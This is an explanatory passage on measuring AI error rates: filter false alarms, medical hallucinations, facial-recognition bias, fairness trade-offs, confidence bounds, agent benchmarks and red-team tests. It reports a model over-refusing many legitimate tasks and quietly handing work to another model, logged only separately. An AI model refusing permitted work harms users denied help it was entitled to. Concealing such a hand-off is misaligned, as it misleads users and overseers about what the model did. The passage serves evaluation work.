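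*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters for missed unsafe requests and false alarms. One of the best, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. In the benchmark, 57% of requests were unsafe. If only 1% of requests to a real chatbot were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, then out of every 100,000 requests the filter would correctly block about 904, miss about 96, and refuse about 9,000 legitimate ones.

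Even that estimate may be too optimistic. Wu and colleagues took their unsafe requests from a collection that includes disguised attacks and their safe ones from ordinary conversations, most of which presumably look nothing like an attack. Harmless requests on a dangerous subject, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, are harder to classify. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors on harmless requests matched by topic to harmful ones. Its main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests, while some alternatives blocked fewer but missed many harmful ones. A low rate of false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to these matched requests. The paper notes that none of its results estimates rates in natural traffic.

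A difference in test cases may also explain two very different accounts of the same model. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 very rarely over-refused prompts about usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests the model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work, and almost all of another tester's questions on biology and cybersecurity. A bank's help desk could probably rely on Anthropic's result, but a biology department would do better with the outside testers'. In the long tasks, Fable 5 handed over to a different model partway through and recorded the switch in a separate log, so a user who read only the answer might not have known about it.

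### Errors in generated text

Unlike a flag, which can be wrong in only two ways, a summary or piece of advice can be wrong in several ways at once. Its true negatives would be all the false things it did not contain, which no one can count. Evaluators therefore define kinds of error and count how many outputs contain each.

| Error | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, or hallucination | The text includes something that has no basis in the source | A summary mentions a follow-up with a rheumatologist that nobody had arranged |
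| Distortion | The text changes the meaning of something in the source | "Possible drug reaction" becomes "drug allergy" |
| Omission | The text leaves out something the reader needs | A summary leaves out that staff had raised a stroke alert |
| Failure to escalate | The text does not direct the reader to urgent help | Advice about a suicidal child never recommends going to the emergency department |

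The drug example comes from Mukundan and colleagues, and the others are from real outputs in two medical studies.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department. They instructed it not to add any information. Two emergency physicians in training then compared each summary with the original note. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries, omissions of relevant information in 47%, and inaccuracies, meaning statements that contradicted the note, in 10%. One third of the summaries had no errors.

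These rates depend a good deal on what the reviewers counted as errors. The most common hallucination (15 instances) occurred when GPT-4 filled a gap where the hospital had removed identifying details from the note, which would not happen with an unedited note. GPT-4 also added follow-up advice that the doctor had not written down, though it was often sensible. Excluding these two groups raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. The reviewers disagreed most often about omissions, because doctors differ on what belongs in a summary.

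A senior physician then scored each error's potential for harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and the average was 0.57. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, less than omissions (0.67) and inaccuracies (0.70), but the worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucination. GPT-4 had filled in a redacted passage by writing that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. The omissions of the stroke alert and of a measurement of pressure inside the eye each scored 4. A low average can include a few errors that might disable someone, so an evaluator should report the worst errors individually.

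The study used a 2023 model, so its percentages are probably a poor guide to current models. It also did not grade summaries written by doctors, who make mistakes too. Mukundan and colleagues cite a separate study of hospital inpatients in which a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote summaries that were more concise and coherent than doctors' summaries but were less complete and contained more errors.

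Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) looked at advice instead of summaries in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. In late 2024 they put 222 questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever, to four public chatbots. Physicians graded the 888 responses without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called a response unsafe if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. The share of problematic responses, a broader category that also covered missing information and poor writing, ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

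The most common fault was answering without first asking about the patient. Several responses recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant. When a parent said a child had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not ask whether it could have been a button battery, which doctors must remove urgently.

### From an error to an injury

Draelos and colleagues estimate that at 43 million medical questions a month, even a 5% rate means more than 2 million unsafe responses. That calculation assumes that real users ask the same mix of questions as the study did. The researchers took their questions from search-engine suggestions and kept only those that asked for advice, because these had the most potential for harm. Each question was a single message with no follow-up, and only one physician judged its answers. An unsafe response also does not always cause injury. For example, advice to give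 a constipated child water is dangerous only if the child is a young infant and the parent follows it.

Williams and colleagues had a sample of real visits, so their error rates describe at least one hospital's discharged patients. But the physician scored *potential* harm, and in practice a clinician would normally check a draft before anyone relied on it. What both studies lack is the later part of this calculation:

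Injuries per year = uses × share with a dangerous error × share of those errors that nobody corrects × share of the uncorrected errors that injure someone

In the study, three errors per 100 summaries scored 4 or more, meaning they had the potential for permanent harm. That rate is very uncertain, but if it held at a hospital that drafts 50,000 summaries a year, the drafts would contain about 1,500 such errors. If clinicians caught 90% of them, 150 would get through, and if they caught half, 750 would. The study doesn't show what share clinicians would catch, or how many of the missed errors would hurt a patient.

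An error report should therefore state how severe each kind of error is, as well as how often it occurs. It should also state whether people can detect the error and reverse its consequences, which Mukundan and colleagues want assessors to consider.

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. A reader who knows the patient may spot an invented appointment immediately, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. Abridge, which sells AI note-taking software to doctors, combines detectability with severity in its grading scheme. It treats a slightly wrong dose as especially severe because the mistake is easy to miss, and it may rate an obvious error as less severe. The reasoning is sensible, but detectability depends on the reader, and a doctor at the end of a night shift will miss more than the colleague who graded the test. Scoring severity and detectability separately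 lets a hospital adjust for that difference.

For the fraud tool, the two errors have nearly opposite profiles. A wrongly flagged applicant notices within days, because the rent money does not arrive. The agency can reverse the error by paying what it owes, but only until the landlord evicts the tenant. A missed fraud costs the agency money that it might recover, except that nobody is looking for it. The severity of a false flag therefore depends heavily on how quickly caseworkers clear it. If each of the 6,700 flags takes two hours to check, the agency needs about eight full-time caseworkers. With four, the backlog grows all year, and the same software with the same error rates does far more damage. (Errors that strike many people at once, as when an update suddenly flags everyone with two jobs, also strain the agency more than the same number spread over a year.)

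### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to a September 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General. The dispute over this rate was partly about what the company had counted. The Attorney General's investigation found that the company's metrics were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

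*Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, an account by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, reports that the company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than .001%. That equals 1 in 100,000, the same figure it gave for "severe" hallucinations. A hospital might reasonably take "critical" and "severe" to be two grades of error, but could not have told from the rates how they differed.

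To check such a rate, a buyer needs to know what makes a hallucination severe, whether the 100,000 are summaries or sentences, who looked for the errors, and whether they looked before or after clinicians had corrected the drafts. The definition alone can greatly change the result. Of the 100 GPT-4 summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, but 1% contained hallucinations with the potential for severe permanent harm. Those summaries came from different software, so they are not evidence of Pieces' own rate. The meaning of "hallucination" was also open to interpretation. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the term in the Texas case as covering output that is "incorrect or misleading". That would include distortions, which Williams and colleagues counted separately.

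Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company also said that the industry lacked a system for classifying hallucinations by risk and that it was working on one. The settlement carried no financial penalty and did not establish the true rate.

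For five years, unless the parties end it early, the settlement requires Pieces either to explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and about misuses that make errors more likely. These terms make it possible to check the metric Pieces chooses, but don't require it to choose a useful one. By the time of the settlement, Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate was per summary, they should contain fewer than 54 severe hallucinations, and a hospital that knew the definition could search its own records for them.

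## Populations: whose cases the result describes

The fraud tool wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants on average, but few of them may face a 5% risk. Suppose 80,000 of the year's 100,000 applicants are citizens and 20,000 are foreign nationals. In both groups, 2% of applicants commit fraud and the tool catches 90% of them, but it wrongly flags honest applicants at different rates.

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals | All |
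|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 78,400 | 19,600 | 98,000 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 3,136 (4%) | 1,764 (9%) | 4,900 (5%) |
| Frauds flagged | 1,440 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 17% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 95.9% | 91.0% | 94.9% |

Foreign nationals make up a fifth of the honest applicants and more than a third of those the tool wrongly flags. A rule against flagging people solely for their nationality would not prevent this disparity, because the tool may be reacting to something that is correlated with nationality, such as a short payroll history.

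Caseworkers need these figures because a flag on a foreign national is right about one time in six, and a flag on a citizen nearly one time in three. The agency needs them because it may be breaking discrimination law. An insurer would want them too, since 1,764 people with the same grievance might bring a single large claim. None of them can get the figures unless someone records nationality in the test data, and the same goes for age, disability or any other trait that might matter. (The finer the groups, the fewer cases in each and the less certain the rates.)

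### Target population, source and sample

The target population is everyone the claim is meant to cover, in this case everyone who will apply for housing benefit while the claim holds. Nobody has a list of next year's applicants, so an evaluator has to draw cases from a source, such as last year's applications. Statisticians call this source a sampling frame. The sample is the set of cases the evaluator tests.

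Both the list and the sample drawn from it can leave people out. Last year's list omits anyone who becomes eligible under this year's rules. The sample may also omit files that investigators could not decide, which are probably the hardest ones for the tool too. A larger sample solves neither problem. If the company had tested 10,000 of the first region's closed files instead of 1,000, it would still have learned only about that region's closed files.

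A population can consist of people, exam questions (as in one example from Chouldechova and colleagues), documents, coding tasks or whole conversations, and the choice affects what a rate means. Suppose applicants had to reapply every three months and the tool had a 5% false positive rate per application. If its errors were independent, about 19% of honest applicants would receive at least one false flag in a year. If the errors came from something lasting, such as having two jobs, fewer people would receive false flags, but the same people would receive them repeatedly.

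### Facial recognition: a balanced test

UK police run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Each search compares a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns the closest matches, and officers can set a threshold to exclude faces below a certain similarity score.

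The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the reference database and 3,914 for people who were not. In the second kind, any face the software returns above the threshold is a false match.

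| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Even the false match rate for Black subjects is an average of two very different rates. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women produced false matches 9.9% of the time, and searches for Black men 0.4%. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the rate of missed matches differed between groups. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

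The reference database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from each of the three ethnic groups. This balance helps in comparing groups, because each has enough cases to give a usable rate, but it does not make the data representative. The overall false match rate of 2.7% applies to a police force that searches for Black women about as often as for white men. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, 69% of those arrested were white men and 1% were Black women. Weighting the group rates at 0.8 by those figures gives an overall rate of about 0.6%.

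The laboratory did a similar calculation at a threshold of 0.7 to estimate who would appear as the top false match. If the police searched for people in proportion to arrests, Black women would be 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the top false matches. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the top false matches. The laboratory points out that the mix of people the police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

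The search involves two populations, the people in the CCTV pictures and the people in the database. A false match harms a stranger in the database, not the unknown person in the picture. The stranger may become a suspect, and usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. Only people with a custody photograph can be falsely matched, so the risk also depends on whom the police have arrested.

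The test photographs were also clearer than many that the police use, with the volunteers' faces in focus and fully visible and their eyes open. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, so it contains far more strangers who might resemble the person in the picture. The BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* reports that police searches in Scotland found a potential match only 2% of the time. Many of the people sought may never have been in the database, so this isn't an accuracy rate. But the report that the BBC describes attributes part of the problem to inadequate custody photographs, and the laboratory's test included few such photographs of its volunteers.

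### Who knew about the group differences

The Home Office says that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that figure only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office described these differences as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the threshold in use.

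Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The council raised the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Among the volunteers, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the correct match rate by only about seven percentage points. Either most of the lost leads were false, or real photographs score much lower than the volunteers' did. The choice of threshold depends heavily on which is true, and nobody can tell from the laboratory's test.

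(Wilding and Boffey also report that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The gap is real, but the multiple is shaky, because the white women's rate of 0.1% probably reflects a single false match.)

The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

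The Home Office's main answer to the bias is that trained officers check every match, but the laboratory did not test that step. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed further evidence. Some users had also uploaded blurred pictures. Wilding and Boffey write that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

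The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. Across a range of thresholds, the software found the right person every time and made no false matches in any group. This large improvement suggests that the old software's differences between groups were avoidable on photographs of this quality. But a perfect score also means that the test was too easy to show where the new software starts to fail. At a much stricter threshold, differences between groups returned, and the software found 95% of the Black men and 90% of the Black women.

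A finding of equal treatment therefore applies only to the algorithm and range of thresholds tested. Essex Police said it would use a threshold of at least 0.6 for live facial recognition to achieve equitable false positive rates. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, that number came from a test of NEC's software, but Essex uses Corsight's. Each company has its own scoring scale (Idemia's thresholds run into the thousands), so a threshold from one product can't be applied to another.

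### Cases whose outcome nobody sees

The laboratory knew who every volunteer was, so it could identify every error. Evaluators who work from an institution's records usually know the truth about only some cases, and the institution's own decisions determine which ones, which is called selective observation. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Police records contain only the offenses that somebody detected and recorded. In medicine, a patient whom a model rates as likely to die may survive because the warning led doctors to treat her, and the correct warning then looks like a false alarm in the record.

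Selective observation can make groups with the same fraud rate appear different. Suppose the benefit agency investigates a random half of foreign nationals' applications and a random tenth of citizens', and fraud is still at 2% in both groups. Investigators will find 200 of the 400 frauds by foreign nationals and 160 of the 1,600 by citizens. The agency's records will then show fraud in 1% of foreign nationals' applications and 0.2% of citizens'. This fivefold difference comes entirely from the different rates of investigation. A tool trained and tested on these records would appear accurate in rating foreign nationals as higher risk.

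Mukundan and colleagues distinguish this gap in coverage from records that are wrong and from records that are correct but measure something other than what the evaluator wants to know. Making a model agree better with the available records does not close the gap or make the records measure the right thing. The benefit agency can close the gap with the same random checks that help it monitor the tool. Few employers will hire people at random to see how they do, so an employer may have to limit its claim to the kinds of applicants it has hired before.

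### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues, describes a well-known case of a record that measured the wrong thing. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that gave extra care to people with complex needs. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's cost, reasoning that sicker patients cost more.

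Sicker patients cost more on average, but the relationship differs by race. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm scored patients by predicted cost, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic enrollment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

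The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared predicted and actual costs for each group would have found little wrong. Group error rates depend on the quality of the *label*, the recorded answer that counts as true. For the fraud tool, the label is an investigator's verdict. If investigators more often mistake foreign nationals' errors on the form for deceit, the 9% false positive rate in the table could be too low. The EU AI Act touches on this problem because its data-quality duties for high-risk systems cover assumptions about what the data measure.

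### When fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect labels, there is a limit to how equally an imperfect tool can treat two groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved this in 2017 for risk scores, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions that sound reasonable:

- A score means the same in each group, so that of the people who score 30%, about 30% turn out to be positive cases.
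- People who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in each group.
- People who turn out to be negative cases have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the base rate is the same in both groups or the score predicts every case perfectly.

Something similar is true of yes-or-no flags. If sensitivity and the false positive rate are equal across groups, a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by the same number in each group, so groups with different odds before the flag still have different odds after it. An example is two groups of 10,000 applicants with different rates of fraud.

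| | Group with 10% fraud | Group with 2% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Honest applicants flagged | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 490 of 9,800 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 27% |

The tool makes both errors at the same rate in each group, but a flag is far less reliable in the second. To raise the share of flags that are correct in the second group to 67% without missing more fraud, the company would have to cut false flags there from 490 to 90. That would lower the group's false positive rate to 0.9%, and honest people in the first group would be more than five times as likely to be falsely flagged as those in the second.

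The second arrangement would pass a rule requiring equal predictive values and the first would fail it. A rule requiring equal false positive rates would reverse those results, so neither rule is a neutral test for bias. For a tool that stops rent payments, equal false positive rates seem the better choice, because honest applicants have the most to lose and the false positive rate is their risk of being wrongly flagged. Predictive value would matter more to someone deciding how much weight to give a flag.

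A rule of this sort also needs to limit how high the error rates can be. Without one, the company could equalize its rates for citizens and foreign nationals by raising the citizens' rate from 4% to 9%, which would wrongly flag 3,920 more people and help no one. The company could not cite the theorem to excuse the original gap, because fraud is equally common in those two groups. A company that blames different base rates should have to show how it measured them, because investigating one group more than another can by itself produce a fivefold difference in the measured rates.

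### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems, which residents can open with their faces. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company promised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website from 2018 to 2024. It had submitted its algorithms to NIST, whose published tests showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC alleged that the company had no testing to support its promise. In a home security system, a higher false match rate for one group would make it easier for a stranger to pass for a resident from that group.

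The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleges that the company used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Such variants may help software handle changes in lighting or angle, but they don't add people to the population.

The meaning of "bias" in the advertisement was open to dispute. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition of bias, and that he was not voting to adopt one. He supported the charge because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it and therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

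This seems right, and it makes an unqualified promise of "zero bias" very hard to keep. If fraud rates differed between groups, the seller of an imperfect fraud tool could not satisfy every reasonable interpretation of that promise at once. The seller could still report that the false positive rate at a cutoff of 70 was 4% for citizens and 9% for foreign nationals, which is less appealing in an advertisement but can be checked.

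Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that IntelliVision settled and that the FTC announced the final order in January 2025. According to the FTC, the order bars the company from misrepresenting how its software performs across genders, ethnicities and skin tones. Any claim that the software lacks bias now requires competent and reliable testing.

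### New York City's hiring audits

New York City chose a measure that doesn't require a correct answer. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates a *selection rate* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of them. This rate is the share of applicants in the category whom the tool moves forward or, if the tool gives scores, the share who score above the median. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected category to get an *impact ratio*, for which the law sets no minimum.

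An impact ratio measures how a tool distributes opportunities, but not how often it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job that 300 of each could do well, and the tool moves 300 of each forward. The impact ratio is 1.0 because the tool selects men and women at the same rate. But if 270 of the chosen men and 150 of the chosen women are qualified, the tool has rejected 10% of the qualified men and 50% of the qualified women.

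A low impact ratio is ambiguous too. If 300 of the 1,000 men and 150 of the 1,000 women were qualified, a tool that moved forward 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of the others, regardless of sex, would move forward 340 men and 220 women. The impact ratio would be 0.65 even though the error rates were the same for both sexes. It would still be worth asking why so few women counted as qualified, since the employer's definition might be at fault.

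The auditor generally could not calculate error rates even if the law required them, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Selection rates have the advantage of needing only data that an employer or vendor already has. But the data may not describe the employer's own applicants. The city's rules allow an employer that has never used a tool to rely on an audit of other employers' data, so a hospital hiring nurses could publish ratios based on applicants for warehouse jobs.

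## How much testing a stated error rate needs

The fraud tool wrongly flags 9% of honest foreign nationals and 4% of honest citizens, but how far the agency can trust those rates depends on how many people were tested. Suppose the random national sample contained 1,020 applications. About 20 would be fraudulent, and the 1,000 honest ones would include about 200 from foreign nationals. The 9% would then come from 18 wrongful flags among 200 people, and another random sample of 200 could easily have produced 13 or 24.

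### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. The simplest way to calculate one starts from the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate:

Standard error = √[rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of cases] = √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200) = 2 percentage points

About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so 18 flags in 200 give an interval of 9% plus or minus 4 points, or 5% to 13%. This shortcut is inaccurate for small samples and low rates. If the tool had flagged nobody, for example, the interval would have zero width. Wilson's method includes the true rates that would make 18 flags in 200 unsurprising, which gives about 6% to 14%. If the agency drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

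| Rate | Result in the sample | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, foreign nationals | 18 of 200 | 9% | 6% to 14% |
| False positives, citizens | 32 of 800 | 4% | 3% to 6% |
| Sensitivity | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

The tool might therefore wrongly flag about 1,100 to 2,700 of the year's 19,600 honest foreign nationals. The 5-point gap between the groups has an interval of about 1 to 10 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, but its size is very uncertain.

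Sensitivity is the least certain of the three, because a random sample contains so little fraud. The agency could add more known frauds to the test and calculate sensitivity from those alone, as long as it found them through random checks and not by following investigators' suspicions.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases. The agency would need about 3,100 honest foreign nationals to estimate the 9% rate to within 1 percentage point. A random sample of all applications would have to include about 16,000 people to contain that many. The agency could test far fewer people by sampling foreign nationals more heavily, but it would then have to weight the groups correctly when calculating an overall rate.

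### When no test fails

Suppose the company also sells the agency a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The agency most fears that the chatbot will tell someone to ignore an eviction notice. Testers ask it 6,000 questions and find no error that serious.

If the chatbot fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

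(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 6,000 clean tests the bound is 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. If applicants ask the chatbot 3 million questions a year, a failure rate at the bound would mean 1,500 serious failures. The test results are consistent with both that number and zero.

Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to one in a million would take 3 million tests without an error, the equivalent of a full year of use. Supporting Pieces Technologies' advertised rate of less than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 would take about 300,000 checked outputs with no severe hallucinations. At the strictest threshold tested, the UK police's facial recognition software made no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. That puts the bound at about 1 in 1,300,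 which would still allow 19 false matches in a month of 25,000 such searches.

One failure in 6,000 tests raises the upper bound on the error rate only to about 1 in 1,260, so reporting it hurts a seller less than the seller might expect.

### Tests that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes independent tests. But testers are more likely to write 60 templates and have a program produce 100 variants of each, by changing names, dates and rents, than to write 6,000 separate questions. If the chatbot answers one variant correctly, it will probably answer the other 99 correctly too, so those 99 add little evidence.

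The correlation between results from the same template, written ρ, measures how little. At 0, variants are as informative as unrelated questions. At 1, they all succeed or fail together, and 6,000 tests are worth only 60. With m variants per template, the number of tests has to be divided by the *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. The 6,000 tests then provide as much information as about 290 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.05% to about 1%. Over 3 million uses, the higher bound would allow about 31,000 failures instead of 1,500.

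| Test design, with ρ = 0.2 | Design effect | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 unrelated questions | 1 | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 600 templates, 10 variants each | 2.8 | 2,140 | 0.14% |
| 60 templates, 100 variants each | 20.8 | 290 | 1.0% |
| 60 templates, 1,000 variants each | 200.8 | 300 | 1.0% |

The last design uses ten times as many tests as the one before it but provides almost no additional information. However many variants a template has, together they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent tests, which is five here.

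The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. The estimate has to come from an earlier version or a more common kind of error, and ρ may be different for the rare error that matters. Giving the bound for several values of ρ would be more honest than choosing one.

Similar limits apply to tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 agent benchmarks and scored how well their rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models do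 better in one scaffold than in another.

Adding similar tasks would barely help with that problem. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an infinite number of them would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the evaluators had tried so few scaffolds (two or three per benchmark in the main dataset). For rankings across different kinds of work, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures concern rankings, not error rates, but they are another reason for a buyer to test the complete system.

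### Running the same test again

Repeating a question shows how consistent a system is. A chatbot that scores 80% might always be right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, or it might be right 80% of the time on every question. In the first case, applicants who ask one of the questions it gets wrong will get a wrong answer however often they ask. In the second, asking again helps, though an applicant may not know which answer to believe.

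NIST's current guidance on evaluation statistics, AI 800-3, separates these two kinds of variation. In one of its examples, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results on the table problems varied less from run to run, but more from question to question, than their results on the logic problems.

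The guidance also shows that the standard error depends on which questions the claim covers. For a claim about similar questions outside the benchmark, the usual formula (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions) gives a valid interval, and running each question more times can narrow it. For a claim about only the benchmark's own questions, the same formula makes the interval too wide. NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, which gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. NIST asks evaluators to state their model and disclose those assumptions.

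Some uses require an agent to succeed many times in a row, which is hard to predict from a few trials. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 77% chance of succeeding five times in a row but only a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row, so five successes in five trials don't show that an agent will always succeed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) compared two ways of predicting performance over 60 runs from five runs per task. Extrapolating from each task's own success rate was off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. First estimating how success rates are distributed across all the tasks reduced the error to between 1 and 7 points. For sequences no longer than the number of runs observed, extrapolating from each task's own rate did better on two of the three datasets.

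### What attack tests establish

Suppose red-teamers send the agency's chatbot 500 messages designed to extract another applicant's records, and 40 succeed. The 8% success rate is for those testers' attacks and doesn't measure how often the chatbot leaks records in ordinary use, where such attacks are rare.

Someone who knew how common such attacks were could convert one rate into the other. If one message in 10,000 were an attack of this kind, 3 million messages would include 300 attacks, and about 24 would succeed. But nobody knows that share before launch, and it would change as attackers copied whatever worked. A determined attacker can also try repeatedly. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

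Attack tests are better suited to other questions. A single successful attack proves that a failure is possible and usually shows how it happens, which the company needs to know to fix it. The time and skill the attack took indicate who else could do it. Giving the same testers the same time with two versions of the chatbot can show which is harder to break.

If the testers find no failures, this shows only that these people found none with the time and access they had. The rule of three can't be used to calculate a failure rate from this result, because the attacks are not a random sample. The same is true of the attack tests that some insurers use for certification. The result is even weaker evidence if the model may have recognized the test.

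Evaluators should also report the two kinds of test separately. If the testers combined their 500 attacks with 5,500 ordinary questions that caused no leaks, the overall failure rate would be 0.7%, which would not show how often either attackers or ordinary applicants cause leaks.

### Errors by the grader

Someone has to decide which of the chatbot's answers are failures. For thousands of answers, that is often another AI model, and like the fraud tool it has a sensitivity (for dangerous answers) and a specificity (for safe ones). The rate it reports mixes correct marks with false alarms:

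Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

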